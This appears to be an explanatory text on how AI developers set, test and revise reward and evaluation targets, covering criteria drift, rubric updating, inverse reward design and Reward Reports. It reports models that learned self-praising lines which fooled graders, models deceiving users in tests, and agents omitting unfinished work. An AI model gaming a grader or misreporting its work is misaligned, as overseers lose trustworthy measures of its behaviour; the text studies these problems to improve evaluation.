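A written limit also has to say how many attempts a company gets. Suppose a company will release a model only if it deceives users in fewer than 1% of 200 test runs, which means no more than once. A model that really deceives users 2% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing:

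0.98²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.09

If the company trains ten equally deceptive versions and tests each one separately, and each has a 9% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The company could leave its limit unchanged, report the passing result truthfully and still release a model that is twice as deceptive as the limit allows. To prevent this, it would need to record every version it tested and give the chosen one a final test on new scenarios.

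Those precautions keep the company from skewing the result, but the company also has to count the right thing. If its test counts only false statements, a model can pass by leaving out the facts a user most needs.

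## Revising the written target after seeing behaviour

A company may discover only after testing that its definition of deception doesn't cover misleading omissions. It can then keep a definition it knows is wrong, or change the definition and risk choosing one that suits the results. Researchers have studied how people change their criteria after seeing what a system does, and whether those changes lead to better systems.

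### Why a target is never complete at the start

A written target has to cover situations its writers haven't met. A chatbot can produce an unlimited variety of answers, and training pushes it towards whichever kinds earn reward, including kinds nobody thought to rule out. Few people would have listed self-praise as a fault before seeing it, but *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". These lines often fooled the grader.

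A system can also change the world its target describes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of navigation software that helped to clog suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers along a short cut that worked only when few cars took it. The target "Find each driver the fastest route" could have seemed complete until many people used the software. Gilbert and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify everything in advance.

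Some gaps are avoidable, though. In Bond and colleagues' study, a simple warning led students to add objectives to their lists. A team that doesn't look for missing objectives at the start, and plans to fix the target later, will have to learn about avoidable gaps from the system's mistakes.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes in a grader's criteria that come from looking at outputs. They asked nine practitioners who had built products with language models to design automatic checks for a simple task. For this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each person or thing. In sessions of up to 40 minutes, participants chose criteria, many of which GPT-4 had suggested, and gave outputs a thumbs up or down. Software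 then picked the checks that best matched their grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first required every listed item to be a proper noun. After grading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were. Another noticed that some outputs said "#Nike" and others "Nike", and became unsure what the rule about hashtags should be.

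Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that more time would have solved it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular model's behaviour.

Someone who adds a criterion may have discovered something they wanted all along, but someone who accepts "most" because the model often fails at "all" may be lowering the standard to fit the model. The study can't separate these explanations, since it had no independent record of what participants wanted. Most participants also began with suggested criteria for someone else's task, and people who had written their own careful target might have changed it less.

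*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also questions whether the drift is genuine or just a reaction to the particular outputs people see. In that study, experts and lay users paid less attention to some themes when they wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their focus. Bond and colleagues' students also missed more objectives after seeing four examples. Writing a list before looking at any outputs therefore makes sense, even if the list will change afterwards.

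### Fixed and updated rubrics

Training experiments can test whether updated criteria lead to better results. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model with human-written rubrics. In the updated version, a second language model compared the current model's answers with those from an earlier version and turned any important differences into extra criteria. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric writer alongside the model and rewarded the writer for criteria that separated good answers from bad ones.

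In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system for video scripts that could replace a criterion when all eight scripts for a request got full marks on it, because it no longer helped to distinguish them. In one case, every script included the elements the user had asked for, and the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script failed this criterion because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which didn't explain the supernatural events.

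The table shows scores out of 100 on tests that stayed the same throughout.

| Study and test | Before rubric training | Fixed rubrics | Updated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, general questions | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Ding and colleagues, health questions, smaller model | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| Ding and colleagues, health questions, larger model | 34.3 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
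| Tian and colleagues, a rubric for each script request | 63.7 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, a shared rubric for each type of video | 63.7 | 72.8 | 73.9 |

Updating helped in every row, but some of the improvement may be superficial. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's, Rezaei and colleagues' updated rubrics raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. In Tian and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the test, but human raters also preferred the updated version, choosing it in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed version in 13.

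The choice of method matters a great deal. When Ding and colleagues tried Rezaei and colleagues' method on health questions, the smaller model scored 8.0, compared with 27.8 with fixed rubrics, and the larger model scored about the same with either. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a different updating method raised the score of a model that writes research reports by up to 2 points, but Tian and colleagues' adaptation of that method scored 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Both methods had beaten fixed rubrics in their inventors' own tests. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but these results are a reason not to assume that every update will help.

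Better preparation can bring some of the same benefit. In *DR Tulu*, a model trained with one general rubric averaged 54.8 across four tests, while a model trained with rubrics written after searching the web for each question averaged 56.7. Both kinds of rubric were fixed, so the difference came from what the rubric writer knew at the start.

Tian and colleagues' best version replaced old criteria with descriptions of flaws. It scored 75.8, compared with 74.0 when the new criteria described desirable qualities. Seeing outputs may help most with writing criteria about flaws, since Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly left flaws out.

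These experiments changed the rubrics used in training but not the final test, so they are evidence for updating a proxy but little evidence about whether to update the target. Ding and colleagues also rewarded their rubric writer for staying close to physicians' rubrics. When they removed this and all other outside guidance, the smaller model's score on the health questions fell only from 36.6 to 34.0, but its score on a second medical test fell from 60.5 to 41.7, below the 56.0 it had scored before any training. Training with fixed physicians' rubrics led to a similarly low score of 42.2 on that test, so the best result came from updating the criteria while keeping them tied to a stable standard.

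In an experiment on improving the software around an AI agent, *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) found that a fixed rubric led to larger shortfalls on new tasks than an updated one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot can allow for gaps in its reward function before anyone has found them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer intended. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

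P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, w\* is the set the designer intended, and M is the training environment. The path ξ is what the robot does in M when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that path, such as steps on grass. The expression in square brackets is therefore how good the robot's behaviour really is. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

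P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) × P(w\*)

In this invented example, a robot loses 1 point per step. On the training map it can take a 4-step route, with 2 of the steps on grass, or a 6-step dirt path. Before seeing the written reward, the robot considers it equally likely that grass costs nothing extra or 3 extra points per step. The designer writes the 3-point penalty, which sends the robot along the dirt path. With β = 1, and only these two rewards to choose between, the probabilities are:

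| Intended extra cost of grass | Value of grass route | Value of dirt path | Chance of writing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 12% |
| 3 | −10 | −6 | 98% |

The robot should now be 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.12) = 89% sure that the designer wants to protect the grass.

The written reward doesn't mention lava, and the training map contains none. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it lead to the same path on that map, so the omission gives the robot no information about whether lava should be penalised. If the robot initially assigned a 50% chance to a 10-point lava penalty, it should still do so. Suppose each step loses one point, and the robot later has to choose between 3 steps that cross one square of lava and a 7-step detour. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst plausible reward compares −13 with −7 and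 takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in simulated grid worlds. Their robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even in versions where it had no label for lava and received only raw sensor readings. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the familiar kinds of ground.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold the designer forgot to mention. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but most people who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty made the same kind of mistake. Treating a reward as reliable only where someone tested it would still have helped there, because many of those rewards failed only in the harder layouts.

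### Searching for cases that expose a faulty reward

Caution protects the robot without telling the designer what is missing. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the software ask:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few situations.
2. The software estimates which rewards the designer might have intended.
3. It finds the new situation in which the designer's answer should reduce this uncertainty most.
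4. The designer sees the situation and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

In the grid example, a map with lava could provide 1 bit of information by settling a 50:50 question. Another map with grass could provide at most about 0.5 bits, because the robot already assigns 89% probability to one answer about grass. The software would therefore show the designer the map with lava.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded roads. It also found failures that a person might not look for, including a crash on a road with only two other cars.

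In a second test, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution revised rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and their method produced the fewest violations on average. Searching only for rule violations would have missed some of the cases that experts rated worst, such as near-collisions, because the cars broke none of the rules.

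The software can propose only situations that its simulator can produce. If nobody included lava in the simulator, it will never ask about lava.

### When people treat the measure as the goal

Designers who revise a proxy many times may forget what it was for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied it in experiments on business strategy published in 2012 and 2013. In the 2012 work, people paid according to a single measure of a strategy were more likely to treat the measure as the strategy than people paid according to several.

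In the later work, helping to choose the strategy reduced surrogation, but just discussing the options was not enough. By analogy, the engineers who adjust a reward function should help choose its target, not just receive a copy. This is a reasonable guess rather than an established result, because reward design differs from running a business. It would also be a partial remedy at best, since the car-loan analyst who stopped mentioning the "quality" of leads belonged to the team that had defined it.

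### Revising without fitting the target to the results

The example of the company that tested agents for candour about unfinished work shows how a sensible change to the target can mislead. Agent A disclosed 29 of the 32 obstacles it saw, but failed because its confidence interval started below the required 80%. Suppose someone reads the three failures and finds that each involved a missing column heading, which no manager would care about. If those cases are excluded, the agent scores 29 out of 29 and passes, because its interval now starts at about 88%.

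Ignoring trivial gaps may be right, but the company has looked for them only among the failures. It should apply the new rule to every task and to both agents, preferably by asking someone who doesn't know which agent passed which task to decide what counts as trivial. It should also record each change:

| Version | Date | Change | Target or proxy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 March | First version | Both | |
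| 1.1 | 16 March | A mention in an attached log no longer counts as telling the user | Proxy | Managers don't open the logs |
| 2.0 | 30 March | Trivial gaps no longer count as unfinished work | Target | Managers said they would ignore such warnings |

The fourth column matters because the two kinds of change have different consequences. Version 1.1 measures the same thing more accurately, so the company can regrade its stored messages and keep comparing agents. Version 2.0 measures something else, so the company should report the old and new results separately. A change to the target also needs approval from whoever set it, while an engineer can usually fix the grader without approval. The record lets readers judge whether a change was reasonable, as with departures from a preregistered plan.

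The old outputs inspired the new rule, and a record can't correct for that, so the company needs fresh tasks, including some close to the new boundary between trivial and important gaps. If Agent A does disclose nearly every important gap, it should pass those tasks too. Once the company uses fresh tasks to revise the rule again, they are no longer fresh, so it should keep some in reserve.

### Reward Reports

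Gilbert and colleagues propose a format for this kind of record, called a Reward Report. It has six sections:

| Section | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the performance metrics and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
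| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and measured its parts |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes |

The format's second section keeps the goal separate from the metrics, so a reader can see which one changed. In the last section, designers are asked to name in advance the events that should make them reconsider, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. The change log records when and why each update happened. The format calls for evaluation at each revision but doesn't specifically require fresh test cases.

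Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. They worked with the designers of the chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expressed the hope that the reports would eventually help regulators certify systems.

Developers show little sign of having adopted the format. The Reward Reports website lists no organisation that uses it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses it as an example of documentation that changes with a system. Lambert teaches it to students in *Deep RL Course documentation*, but Lambert is also one of its inventors. A company could be using something similar internally without publishing it. Without reports from real projects, nobody can yet compare teams that keep such a record with teams that don't.
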